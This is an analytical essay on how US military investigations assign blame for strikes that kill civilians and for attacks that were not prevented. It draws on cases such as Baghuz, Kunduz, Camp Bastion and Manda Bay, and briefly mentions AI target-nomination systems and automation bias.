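# Blame for missed threats and blame for wrongful strikes in military organizations

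## Two kinds of error and how militaries investigate them

Before an armed force attacks a target, someone usually proposes it, intelligence analysts examine the evidence, a lawyer may give advice, and a commander or delegate decides whether to approve it. Anyone in this process who can approve, reject or hold the target is a reviewer. Reviewers seldom have complete evidence. They may have to judge whether a target is a threat from an hour of drone footage, an intercepted call and a warehouse's resemblance to others where the enemy kept rockets.

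The judgment can come out in four ways:

| | The target is a threat | The target is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | The strike hits a real threat | Wrongful strike |
| **Reviewer rejects** | Missed threat, if the target later does harm | No strike and no harm |

A wrongful strike kills civilians or hits a civilian object by mistake, whether or not anyone breaks the law. A missed threat is a real threat that does harm after a military fails to detect it, fails to act on it or rejects it as a target. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran raised questions about both errors within a week. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, and NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reported that US strikes had killed children at a girls' school in Minab.

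The table simplifies the work. A reviewer can also hold a target and ask for more footage, which in effect rejects it while the hold lasts. And not every civilian death is an error. In *Towards Accountability*, a law review article on US investigations of civilian harm, Chappell points out that an attack can be lawful even when the attacker knows it will kill civilians, as long as the harm is not excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

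The two errors are also discovered in different ways. A wrongful strike leaves bodies and rubble, and relatives who may complain. Most wrong rejections probably go unnoticed. A wrong rejection becomes a missed threat only if the target goes on to do harm, and even then somebody has to connect the attack with a file that a reviewer closed days or weeks earlier.

### Who reviews a target

US doctrine divides targeting among many people. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the commanders of the component forces (such as air and maritime) develop targets and nominate them to the joint force commander, who runs the operation. That commander's intelligence staff analyze and validate them, the operations staff coordinate the attacks, and a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The joint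 force commander approves a prioritized list of targets or delegates the approval.

A separate Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction sets out procedures for vetting targets, validating them and removing them from a list, so a nominated target can be dropped at several points. In it, the Joint Chiefs also warn that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies", a line that Aftergood (2016) quoted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* when the document became public.

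This describes deliberate targeting, in which planners know of the target beforehand. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the present 24-hour period, and reviewers have much less time to answer the same questions.

Software now does some of the nominating. In a machine nomination, a system that fuses or scores data puts a target forward for people to approve or reject. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to pick out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to Reuters' *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin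 (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. If so, a person is to blame for a bad approval or a bad rejection. The pace leaves that person little time. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cited a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the US campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day three weeks into the Iran war. That is one target every three to five minutes around the clock, though many reviewers work in parallel and the count does not separate the targets that Maven nominated from the rest.

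### What kind of inquiry follows

After a report of civilian deaths, the usual first step in the US system is a civilian casualty assessment. Mahanty (2020), who helped review more than 220 earlier investigations, writes in *In Search of Answers* that the military adopted these assessments in 2014, when it had more reports than it could investigate in full. Assessors compare the report with strike logs, imagery and other records to decide whether it is more likely than not that a strike killed civilians. A finding that it did does not mean that anyone did wrong.

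These assessments usually don't lead to a fuller investigation. Chappell cites a New York Times review of 1,311 assessments, fewer than 12% of which recommended one. The records often don't show civilian deaths, especially under collapsed buildings. Chappell also cites an internal US government study, which found that initial damage assessments from the air missed the civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases.

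The fuller inquiry is normally a command investigation. The Army's rules for it are in Army Regulation 15-6, *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (Department of the Army, 2016), and soldiers call the result "a 15-6". A commander appoints an officer to gather evidence, make findings and, where appropriate, recommend action. The main purpose is to establish facts, but the officer can also find fault and examine training, policy and leadership.

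Mahanty describes one such inquiry. In June 2008 a US company commander in Paktika, Afghanistan, mistook a father and son digging beside a road for men planting a bomb. When they did not react to warning shots, he ordered his squad to fire, and a bullet killed the father, Naiz Mohamed. The investigation lasted 40 days and produced a report of more than 92 pages. It established that the two had been improving an irrigation trench, and a senior commander who reviewed it concluded that the company commander had failed to identify an enemy threat and had caused an "unnecessary death". Nobody suspected a crime. The case shows that a command investigation can find that an officer was wrong without anyone treating the officer as an offender.

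Commanders have a lot of discretion over whether to order an investigation. Unless they suspect a war crime, they do not necessarily have to investigate an accidental civilian death. They may also have reasons not to, since an inquiry could expose problems in their own command or implicate them personally. The Army regulation bars people with a conflict of interest in the outcome from appointing an investigation, but that does not help much if nobody appoints one.

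Normally, only the Army's top leadership or its inspector general, who examines complaints and misconduct, can authorize an investigation of alleged misconduct by a general. An ordinary investigating officer who comes across such an allegation must notify the inspector general's office through a legal adviser.

The Army's inquiry into the Kuwait attack was a 15-6, and it neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline, according to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. An official told the Associated Press, in *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, that the investigators were trying to establish the facts and circumstances of the attack, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* correctly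 concludes that the lack of a disciplinary recommendation does not establish that there was no misconduct.

The official's distinction is a little too sharp, though. Regulation 15-6 allows recommendations that fit the findings, and the same official said that evidence of malfeasance would have made the Army rethink its approach. The report's conclusion that the Army made "every effort" to protect the soldiers is also disputed. Many of the sworn statements in the same file contradict it, as the Associated Press reported in *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. The inquiry is decent evidence that the Army did not rush to punish anyone, but much weaker evidence that nobody deserved punishment.

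Two other kinds of inquiry can run alongside a 15-6. A safety investigation looks for the causes of an accident, such as a crash, to prevent similar ones. Witnesses may speak under a promise of confidentiality, and commanders cannot use those statements to punish them.

Criminal investigators examine whether someone committed an offense, and their findings can lead to a court-martial, the military's criminal trial. Honest mistakes rarely lead to one. War crimes generally require intent. The International Committee of the Red Cross and some international tribunals accept recklessness as enough, but common-law countries tend to read intent more narrowly, as Chappell explains. US military law also has a lesser offense, dereliction of duty, which covers negligence and could in principle apply to either kind of error.

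### What a person stands to lose

Most military discipline happens without a trial. A letter of reprimand is one of the milder penalties, but it can do lasting damage if a general signs it and it goes into the soldier's permanent file. HonestMOS's *Command Investigations*, an unofficial guide for soldiers under investigation, lists this among the possible results of a 15-6 investigation. A bad evaluation can stop a promotion. More severe penalties include relief for cause, which means removal from a post or command, and nonjudicial punishment, in which a commander can take away pay or, for enlisted soldiers, rank. The Army can also discharge a soldier administratively. A court-martial can send a soldier to prison.

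Commanders can take some of these steps quickly. The Department of the Army does not require a 15-6 investigation before a relief for cause. If a commander does base the action on a 15-6, the soldier must get written notice with the supporting evidence and at least 10 days to reply. Once the authorities open an inquiry that may lead to discipline, they must "flag" the soldier concerned, which suspends promotions and other favorable personnel actions before there are any findings. Military personnel told Mahanty and his co-researchers that the mere word "investigation" can have a chilling effect on troops.

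What should matter to a reviewer, then, is the expected blame for an error, not just the worst sanction on the books. As a rough formula:

*expected blame = chance of discovery × chance that someone traces the error to the reviewer × chance that someone judges it a fault × severity of the sanction*

A mild penalty that follows every error may deter more than a harsh one for an error that nobody discovers. Wrongful strikes are far from certain to be discovered. In a survey of US troops in Iraq that Mahanty cites, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian.

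### How blame could push reviewers toward approval

Suppose that a missed threat ends careers and a wrongful strike leads to a closed file. Approval is then the safer choice for the reviewer, though not for the people at the other end. Machine nomination could make this worse, because the system may keep a record that it flagged the target and that a named person turned it down. The worry is reasonable, but it is a chain of three links, and each could fail separately:

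1. Militaries punish missed threats more than wrongful strikes.
2. Reviewers expect this.
3. The expectation changes what they approve.

To show that the two errors are punished unequally, one would want to compare cases from the same force that involve similar jobs, harm and degrees of fault, and find what share of each error led to each sanction. A list of fired commanders is not enough without knowing how many others made the same error and kept their posts. Any such count omits wrong rejections that nobody noticed and wrongful strikes that an assessor dismissed.

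Evidence about what reviewers expect has to come from them, through surveys, interviews or testimony. Their beliefs may not match the record, since one famous dismissal might influence them more than a hundred cases closed quietly. Some evidence even suggests that fear of blame could discourage strikes. Troops who dread an investigation into civilian deaths evidently expect blame for strikes too. Kahn and colleagues also cite research that has consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action when the outcome is the same. Reviewers who expect to be judged this way have a reason to reject a strike.

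The cleanest test of whether blame affects approvals would give reviewers the same evidence about a target and vary only what they stand to lose from each kind of error. If blame matters, it should change their approval threshold, meaning how probable a threat must seem before they approve the target. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this effect, because the nominations may be good or the commander may have ordered a low threshold. Reviewers may also have automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and which can occur without any fear of blame.

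Past discipline is also difficult to use as evidence because the people whom militaries punish after missed attacks are usually responsible for guarding a base or a ship, while the worry about approvals concerns people who review targets.

The Iranian drone strike in Kuwait illustrates the gap. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, a survivor who filed a whistleblower complaint, accuses the general who commanded the unit and the general who oversaw logistics of failing to better protect the site. His complaint is about thin fortifications and missing drone defenses. ABC News reported that neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone before it hit. No reviewer therefore had the chance to reject it as a target. If the Army had fired both generals, a targeting officer might have concluded that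 missed threats generally endanger careers, but would have learned very little about what happens to someone who turns down a target nomination.

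## Discipline after strikes that kill civilians

The US military has written files on thousands of reports that its strikes killed civilians. Journalists and lawyers have read well over a thousand of these files and found almost no cases of discipline. How much this shows about what happens to people who approve a bad target depends on what the files were for, and on how many of them involve an error that a commander could fairly punish.

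### The Civilian Casualty Files

In 2017 and 2018, the investigative reporter Azmat Khan requested 1,390 civilian casualty assessments under the Freedom of Information Act. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had referred to them in press releases but had published very few. It did not hand them over, so she sued. Over the next three years she received 1,311 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, totaling more than 5,400 pages. The New York Times put most of them online as the Civilian Casualty Files. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes what they had in common.

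The numbers shrink quickly from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Assessments of strikes in this period | at least 2,866 |
| Assessments that Khan obtained | 1,311 |
| Cases that assessors judged credible | 216 |
| Credible cases in which they recommended a full investigation | 25 at most |
| Possible violations of the rules of engagement | 1 |
| Recorded findings of wrongdoing or disciplinary actions | 0 |

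The only possible violation was a breach of the procedure for identifying a target. Chappell overlooks it when summarizing the same newspaper review and writes that there were none.

The last line should be read as zero out of 216, not zero out of 1,311. In the other 1,100 or so cases, the assessors did not accept that a strike had probably harmed civilians, so in their view there was nothing to discipline anyone for. The share of cases with a recommended investigation, just under 12%, is also out of the 216.

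Assessments are separate from disciplinary files, so they may omit discipline that people received. If a commander later reprimanded someone, the letter would go into a personnel file, which the public does not normally see. Some of the assessments are also heavily redacted or lack their attachments. The zero therefore means only that these documents record no discipline.

Hathaway and Khan (2024) write in *“Mistakes” in War* that an assessor who finds a civilian casualty case credible will probably also note whether the strike complied with the rules of engagement, whether there was any wrongdoing and whether anyone recommended discipline. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, defended the lack of discipline when the Times put its findings to him, saying that an honest mistake that kills civilians "is not, in and of itself, a cause for disciplinary actions".

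A bigger difficulty is that many of the 216 cases don't involve an error that anyone could reasonably punish. In more than half of them, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon was on its way. In Mosul in March 2017, for example, the operators twice called off an attack because civilians were in view. When they finally fired, shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart down the road. Khan argues that a wider camera view or an extra drone might have prevented many of these deaths. That may be right, but an operator can't reasonably be blamed for a shortage of drones.

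Without these cases, roughly a hundred remain in which someone may have misidentified a target, overlooked civilians or failed to predict a secondary explosion. If commanders had disciplined somebody in 3% of such cases and the assessors had always recorded it, the chance of finding no discipline in a hundred cases would be about 1 in 20. So the files are decent evidence that discipline was not common in this campaign, but they don't show whether it never happened or happened once or twice.

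Some of the closed cases are hard to attribute to bad luck. In November 2016, a special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria. It saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. It then hit a truck that had come from the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions. The task force treated these as confirmation and got approval to strike three buildings.

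The later assessment contradicted nearly all of this. Analysts found no ammonium nitrate, and the "explosions" were reflections from a nearby building. One of the people running from the compound was a child. Six months of imagery suggested that the place was a cotton gin. According to online reports, nine people had died in the area, but the assessors acknowledged two deaths. Hathaway and Khan found in the file that the assessors had recommended against a full investigation, saying it would not "illuminate any new information or lessons learned". An investigation might have established who accepted white bags as evidence of a bomb factory, and why.

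A full investigation did not necessarily change the result. In July 2016 American forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported 85 fighters killed. The task force investigated and found no evidence of negligence or wrongdoing. It concluded that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died and that no further action was necessary. Khan went to Tokhar in December 2018 and documented the names of the dead in four houses. By her count the bombs had killed more than 120 villagers, and survivors told her there was no sign the Islamic State had been near any of the houses.

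### What other reviews add

The study by Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor, and Khan is not an independent check on the Times findings, because Khan worked on both and the study relies mainly on the same assessments. With a team of research assistants, Hathaway and Khan read the credible cases, picked out those in which a mistake apparently caused the deaths, and discussed the patterns. They compared the files with Khan's visits to strike sites and with material from Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. They acknowledge that this method probably undercounts mistakes, since it starts from cases the military accepted.

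To their knowledge, no court has ever held a US service member criminally responsible for a mistake of this kind. The military does sometimes prosecute deliberate killings, but the punishment may not last. Chappell recalls that President Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, who had ordered soldiers to fire on unarmed civilians.

Separate evidence comes from the study Mahanty worked on, by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy and research group, and the Human Rights Institute at Columbia Law School. The researchers read 228 investigations of reported civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, interviewed current and former officers and officials, and held workshops with service members at West Point and US Africa Command. Most of the documents were command investigations under Regulation 15-6, which go further than the assessments Khan obtained.

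Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* reports that military investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in only 21.5% of the civilian harm incidents studied and visited the site in only 16%. The investigators seldom explained why they had not done more, but commanding officers and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway.

Some investigators had good reasons not to interview witnesses. A witness who talks to Americans may face retaliation, for example. According to Mahanty, investigators substantiated the harm without a visit or an interview in 78% of the Afghan investigations. But confirming a death is easier than working out whether an officer should have known better. Asking the neighbors what the building was and who went in and out helps answer that second question.

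Neither Mahanty nor the Just Security article counts sanctions, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of discipline, but they do allow a comparison with the later system. In the 1,311 assessments from Iraq and Syria, investigators visited the site of a strike once and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. Urban explained that investigators might be unable to reach people in hostile territory, which must often have been true in cities held by the Islamic State. But an officer who has only a short aerial video will rarely find enough evidence to fault a colleague.

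Chappell has no comparable sample of his own. He compares US practice, as described largely by journalists and researchers, with international legal standards for investigating possible war crimes, and concludes that the United States falls short. For scale, he cites an Airwars estimate that US airstrikes killed between 22,679 and 48,308 civilians in seven countries after 2001. His article, the Times series and Hathaway and Khan's study all rely on the same files as evidence that discipline is rare, so they do not confirm it independently.

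### Baghuz, 2019

In March 2019 the Islamic State made its last stand at Baghuz, a town on the Euphrates in eastern Syria. On 18 March its fighters attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, the Americans' local partner, who asked for air support. The American ground force commander received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike area and authorized the strikes.

The confirmation was wrong, according to the New York Times reconstruction of the attack, which Chappell follows. A US drone over the town was filming a large crowd of women and children by the river when an F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on them. As the survivors looked for cover, a jet dropped a 2,000-pound bomb and then another, killing most of them. When an analyst asked on a secure chat who had dropped the bomb, another replied, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

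The military first estimated about 70 dead, and later estimates put the toll at 80. An Air Force lawyer flagged the strike as a possible war crime, which should have led to an investigation of that allegation but, according to the Times, did not. Officials delayed, sanitized and classified reports, coalition forces bulldozed the site, and nobody notified the top leaders. The unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the civilian casualties. Khan writes that this unit was a secret strike cell called Talon Anvil, and that people who worked with it said it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians.

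Task & Purpose, a military news site, quoted an official statement that an investigating officer had looked at the Syria strike and determined that "no disciplinary actions were warranted". The public did not learn of the deaths until the Times published its story in November 2021, more than two and a half years after the attack. Central Command then acknowledged that the strike had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify another 60 of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State had sometimes taken up arms.

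The Pentagon ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett, who reported in May 2022. He faulted the military's earlier handling of the case but found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war, and nobody was disciplined. A senior official conceded that US forces had relied on faulty intelligence from their Syrian partners. The Pentagon published a two-page summary and kept the rest classified.

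Critics objected to the outcome and also to how the military identified the dead. The review concluded that most of the people killed in the strike were probably Islamic State fighters, but the military had counted every adult man among them as a combatant, armed or not. Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* asks why the military still could not say definitively who the dead were.

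The case contains two failures. The ground force commander asked about civilians, or at least received an assurance about them, and the assurance was false. This was arguably an honest mistake. What happened afterwards is harder to excuse, because nobody has to decide under fire whether to pass on a lawyer's warning about a possible war crime. The usual argument for leniency is the pressure of combat, which doesn't apply to delayed reports, yet the people responsible for the delays were treated no differently.

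### Kunduz, Belgrade and what set them apart

US forces have sometimes punished people for wrongful strikes. In October 2015 an American gunship killed 42 staff and patients when it attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to the medical aid group Médecins Sans Frontières. The military disciplined 16 service members, as Hathaway and Khan note, and called the attack a "tragic accident".

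Central Command announced the results of the investigation in April 2016. Sixteen people, including a general, received disciplinary measures that included suspension and removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counseling and retraining. None faced criminal charges. The investigators blamed human errors, made worse by failures of process and equipment, and found that the crew had not known it was firing on a hospital. They also concluded that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Central Command said this was not a war crime because the violations were unintentional, but many legal commentators disagreed.

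The other well-known exception followed an American bomber's strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The strike killed three Chinese journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had nominated the intended target, a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred meters away, but had the wrong location for it. American newspapers reported in April 2000 that the CIA had dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and that its director, George Tenet, had praised an officer who had raised doubts about the target before the strike.

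This was discipline inside a civilian agency, so it is weak evidence of how commanders treat soldiers. It is still one of the few known cases in which somebody questioned a nominated target and was praised for it. But it offers little encouragement to other doubters, because the bombing had publicly proved this one right. If others had listened and dropped the target, the embassy would not have been bombed and the doubter would probably not have been praised.

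The number of deaths does not explain why these two strikes led to discipline:

| Strike | Civilians killed | Known or recorded discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | One CIA dismissal, six reprimands |
| Hawija, Iraq, June 2015 | up to 70 | None recorded |
| Kunduz, October 2015 | 42 | 16 service members |
| Tokhar, July 2016 | 7 to 24 in the US investigation, over 120 in Khan's count | None recorded |
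| al-Jadida, Mosul, March 2017 | at least 103 | None recorded |
| Baghuz, March 2019 | 4 acknowledged, some 60 others disputed | None |

Publicity is a better candidate for explaining which strikes lead to discipline. In *(Un)Accountable*, Berman, Mahanty and Shiel (2023) conclude that the US military and American police forces both focus on select cases, often because of media scrutiny or public outcry. This is a judgment based on interviews, workshops and past cases, not a measured effect. It fits Kunduz and Belgrade well, but Baghuz and the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 were also front-page news, and neither led to discipline.

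A serious military investigation is also not enough to ensure discipline. According to Just Security, 12 military investigators spent several weeks on the al-Jadida strike. They learned that neither the Americans nor their Iraqi partners had known that dozens of civilians were sheltering in the basement, which made the strike look more like a tragedy than a fault.

In both Kunduz and Belgrade, the building itself was indisputably the wrong one. At al-Jadida the pilots were aiming at two Islamic State snipers, and at Hawija they were aiming at a real car-bomb factory. The error in these cases was in the estimate of who else was nearby. At Tokhar and Baghuz the military maintained that many of the dead were fighters. The task force kept calling even the cotton gin a legitimate target, citing a news story about the Islamic State's control of Syrian cotton. The military has much less room to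 make this kind of argument about an embassy or a hospital run by an international aid group.

The victims' standing probably mattered as well. Ordinary families in Mosul also died in attacks on cars and houses that turned out to have no military use, and the assessors recorded no discipline for those attacks. Médecins Sans Frontières and the Chinese government could keep demanding an explanation. But two exceptions are too few to separate the effect of an undeniable error from the effect of a powerful complainant.

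### The case for not punishing, and the critics' answer

Urban defends honest mistakes partly by pointing to time pressure. He told the Times that targeting staff who face a credible threat may not have time to wait, and that the fog of war can lead to decisions that kill civilians. Time pressure was a real problem, since dynamic strikes made up the overwhelming majority of the air campaign. But at the sites Khan visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned well in advance. One of these, on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul in January 2017, killed 16 people in three civilian homes and left three Islamic State buildings down the street untouched.

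Military investigators also point out that a bad strike usually results from many small failures. An analyst misreads a video, a log is out of date, a radio link fails, and it seems unfair to reprimand only the last person involved. That is a sensible objection to blaming one person for everything, but a weaker reason to discipline no one. The Kunduz strike also resulted from accumulated human and technical failures, and Central Command disciplined 16 people, mostly with sanctions well short of a trial.

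Similarly, the claim that nobody broke the law does not rule out discipline, because a commander can remove someone from a post for poor judgment without alleging a crime. The people who decided that a strike was lawful also often belonged to the command that had approved it. Hathaway and Khan argue that a strike described as a mistake can still be a war crime, because some tribunals accept recklessness as the required mental state.

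The best argument against punishment is probably the practical one that a military needs its people to report their own errors. In the older investigations that Mahanty reviewed, 60.5% of the cases began with an internal report. The officers he interviewed described a dilemma between investigating properly and keeping a culture of openness in their units, and said that soldiers resent being second-guessed about decisions they had minutes to make. People would presumably report fewer civilian deaths if every report put a career at risk.

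Some people appear to have hidden their errors, even with so little discipline on record. An analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan, anonymously, that superior officers would often have the cameras pointed elsewhere when "they knew if they'd just hit a bad target". This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish what the officers feared. But it suggests that they expected some kind of trouble, and that reviewers and commanders may feel at least some pressure over wrongful strikes.

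The argument for openness also assumes that the military uses what it learns. If it gives up punishment in order to learn, it should be able to show more learning than it has. Urban said that the military tries to use what it learns, but only a quarter of the credible assessments included any further review, recommendation or lesson, and the forms had no specific boxes for the causes of an error. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, tried to analyze the assessments together for a Joint Chiefs of Staff study in 2018. He told the Times that almost all of his findings were missing from the final version.

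In Khan's reading, the military accepts a deadly strike as long as the right people weighed the right factors and approved it through the chain of command. This is a form of process accountability, in which people answer for how they made a decision rather than for how it turned out. It has merits for people who act on incomplete evidence, but a reviewer can satisfy it by completing the steps, even if the evidence at each step is poor. A former senior official in the campaign against the Islamic State called the procedures a "psychological veneer" for the people involved, who could tell themselves they had done what they needed to do and that "sometimes bad things happen".

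Some critics do not want more individual punishment. In the part of the article on reform, which she wrote without Khan, Hathaway argues that wider criminal liability for individuals would not reduce errors caused by faulty systems. She would rather press states to correct the systems. On that view, making sure the next gunship crew has a working data link and a list of hospitals matters more than the 16 reprimands and removals after Kunduz.

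## Discipline after attacks that were not stopped

The US military keeps files on reports of civilian deaths, but nobody keeps similar files on dismissed warnings. The closest thing to a record of missed threats is a series of inquiries into attacks that killed Americans.

The table covers six attacks since 2000 that killed US personnel and led to a published or reported inquiry. Other attacks also meet these criteria, such as the 2009 attack on Combat Outpost Keating in Afghanistan, after which the Army sanctioned several officers. The six in the table are well known, some because relatives or politicians kept raising them.

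| Attack | US dead | What investigators faulted | Sanctions | Did they last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Cole, Yemen, 12 October 2000 | 17 | Security measures that the captain waived or did not complete | No formal discipline | The captain never got his next promotion |
| Wanat, Afghanistan, 13 July 2008 | 9 | Three commanders' planning and supervision of a new outpost | Three letters of reprimand | No, the Army withdrew all three |
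| Camp Bastion, Afghanistan, 14 September 2012 | 2 | Two generals' judgment of the risk to the base | Both asked to retire, one promotion canceled, one censure recommended | Yes, both retired |
| Tongo Tongo, Niger, 4 October 2017 | 4 | The team's preparation, training and equipment | Several reprimands | In part, the Army withdrew the team leader's |
| Manda Bay, Kenya, 5 January 2020 | 3 | Complacency, a weakly defended airfield, poor handling of intelligence | Administrative punishment for eight people | No reversal reported |
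| Tower 22, Jordan, 28 January 2024 | 3 | Failure to assess an unknown object on the radar, poor drills | Discipline of four officers, according to one family | Unknown |

The USS Cole was refueling in Aden when two suicide bombers brought a boat full of explosives alongside, which the crew took for a harbor craft. A Navy investigator faulted the captain, Commander Kirk Lippold, for waiving or failing to complete about half of the 62 measures in the ship's security plan. His superiors doubted that those measures would have stopped the bombers, and they punished nobody. But senators objected when Lippold came up for promotion, the Navy took his name off the list in 2006, and he retired as a commander. A count of reprimands would miss his case because he lost the promotion without any formal sanction.

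The Army's first inquiry into the attack at Wanat led to no discipline. A retired colonel whose son, a lieutenant, died there pressed for another. The second investigator, a Marine general, found the company, battalion and brigade commanders derelict, and all three received letters of reprimand in 2010. Within months General Charles Campbell reviewed the case and withdrew the letters. He did not think the officers had been negligent, and he considered it a serious step to treat decisions in combat as offenses.

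Militants ambushed a team of American and Nigerien soldiers near the village of Tongo Tongo in Niger. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the Army had reprimanded several people, including Captain Michael Perozeni, the team leader, who had reportedly advised turning back before the ambush. The Army withdrew his reprimand after Defense Secretary James Mattis objected that the blame was falling on junior people. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon won't say if any commanders were fired for deadly attack* reports that the Army tried to promote two of the commanders, although investigators had found the troops poorly prepared, trained and equipped.

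### Camp Bastion and the two generals

The highest-ranking officers to lose their careers in these cases were two Marine major generals, Charles Gurganus, the top Marine commander in Afghanistan, and Gregg Sturdevant, who headed Marine aviation there. In 2012, fifteen Taliban fighters in US Army uniforms broke through the fence at Camp Bastion, killed two Americans and destroyed six Harrier jets. A year later General James Amos, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked both generals to retire. According to ABC News' *Two Marine Generals Asked to Retire for 2012 Attack in Afghanistan* (2013), Amos determined that they "did not take adequate force protection measures". Gurganus lost a promotion to three stars and, as The Independent reported, retired with two. Amos recommended a letter of censure for Sturdevant.

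Both had some decent excuses. According to U.S. Central Command's summary of the investigation, British troops were responsible for protecting Camp Bastion, including the airfield, under an agreement made before Gurganus arrived. Gurganus had tried to put the whole complex under one commander, but a joint U.S.-British board would not agree. Higher headquarters also refused his request for more security troops as his force shrank from about 17,000 Marines to 7,000.

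Inspectors had warned in June 2012 about uncontrolled access to the airfield, and Sturdevant's headquarters had no defense plan of its own. The Christian Science Monitor's *Marine generals fired* reported that the Central Command review concluded Gurganus made an "error in judgment" about the enemy's capabilities and intentions.

In his memorandum on the case, which the U.S. Marine Corps quoted, Amos wrote that the fog of war and a determined enemy "do not relieve a commander of the responsibility" for deciding as a reasonable, prudent commander would. Central Command's spokesman later cited the fog of war to explain why the military did not discipline people for strikes that killed civilians. The fog of war was thus accepted as an excuse for strike crews but not for the generals. This was not one official applying a double standard, since the two spoke years apart and for different organizations.

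### Manda Bay

Manda Bay is the best-documented of the six cases. Between 30 and 40 fighters from al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group linked to al-Qaeda, attacked the American outpost on the Kenyan coast before dawn. Some shelled Camp Simba, where most of the Americans lived, while a larger group attacked the airfield a mile away. Two soldiers driving along the runway to clear it of animals saw shapes through a thermal scope and first took them for hyenas, an Air Force general said at a Department of Defense briefing. The fighters killed one of the soldiers, Specialist Henry Mayfield, and then two contractors, Dustin Harrison and Bruce Triplett, in a plane that was about to take off.

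In a 15-6 investigation completed in December 2020, US Africa Command investigators described a culture of complacency at every level but found no single point of failure. They did not find that misconduct or criminal negligence had directly caused the losses. They did call certain leaders inept, but under the US Manual for Courts-Martial a person who fails through ineptitude is not derelict.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered an independent review, and the Army assigned it to General Paul Funk, who worked with a panel of eleven senior officers and sergeants. In the U.S. Army's *Independent Review of the U.S. Africa Command Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2021), Funk agreed with nearly everything in the first investigation but went further by finding several individuals negligent, meaning that they had not taken the care a reasonably prudent person would. In his view, they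 did not directly cause the deaths, but they left the airfield more vulnerable than it should have been.

The facts had changed little between the two inquiries. Funk had more documents, but he also had broader orders, which required him to examine what particular leaders and staff had done or failed to do. He said at the briefing that this broader scope allowed him to identify negligent people. A 15-6 investigation may therefore find nobody at fault only because the commander set a narrow scope.

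Much of what Funk criticized was mundane. Since 2017 Kenya had been at an alert level that meant an attack was likely, yet Americans at the base were getting passes to visit the village and a nearby beach. The airfield had an open perimeter. The base's defense plan required yearly risk assessments, but the latest dated from 2017. The senior sergeant responsible for base defense told investigators about one plan, "Never exercised it. Talked about it." When the shooting began, one of two sergeants at a guard tower drove to Camp Simba to report in person, although he could have used a radio or a phone. The other took cover and left two guards on their own.

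Funk also cleared some people, including the commander of the air wing two levels above the base, who had visited a month before the attack. The commander noticed the risks, ordered a temporary wire fence and made the permanent fence the wing's first priority. Al-Shabaab attacked anyway, but Funk judged the commander by these decisions and found no negligence. This is process accountability, and it gave the commander a way to avoid blame without harming anyone. A reviewer who fears blame for a missed threat has fewer harmless options when a target is doubtful than an officer who can put up a fence, though the reviewer can sometimes ask for more footage.

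The handling of intelligence comes closest to the work of target reviewers, because some personnel at Manda Bay in effect rejected a threat. They received a threat report but decided it was not credible, so they did not share it with the commander responsible for defending the base. The Army redacted the names and much of the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether Funk counted these people among the negligent.

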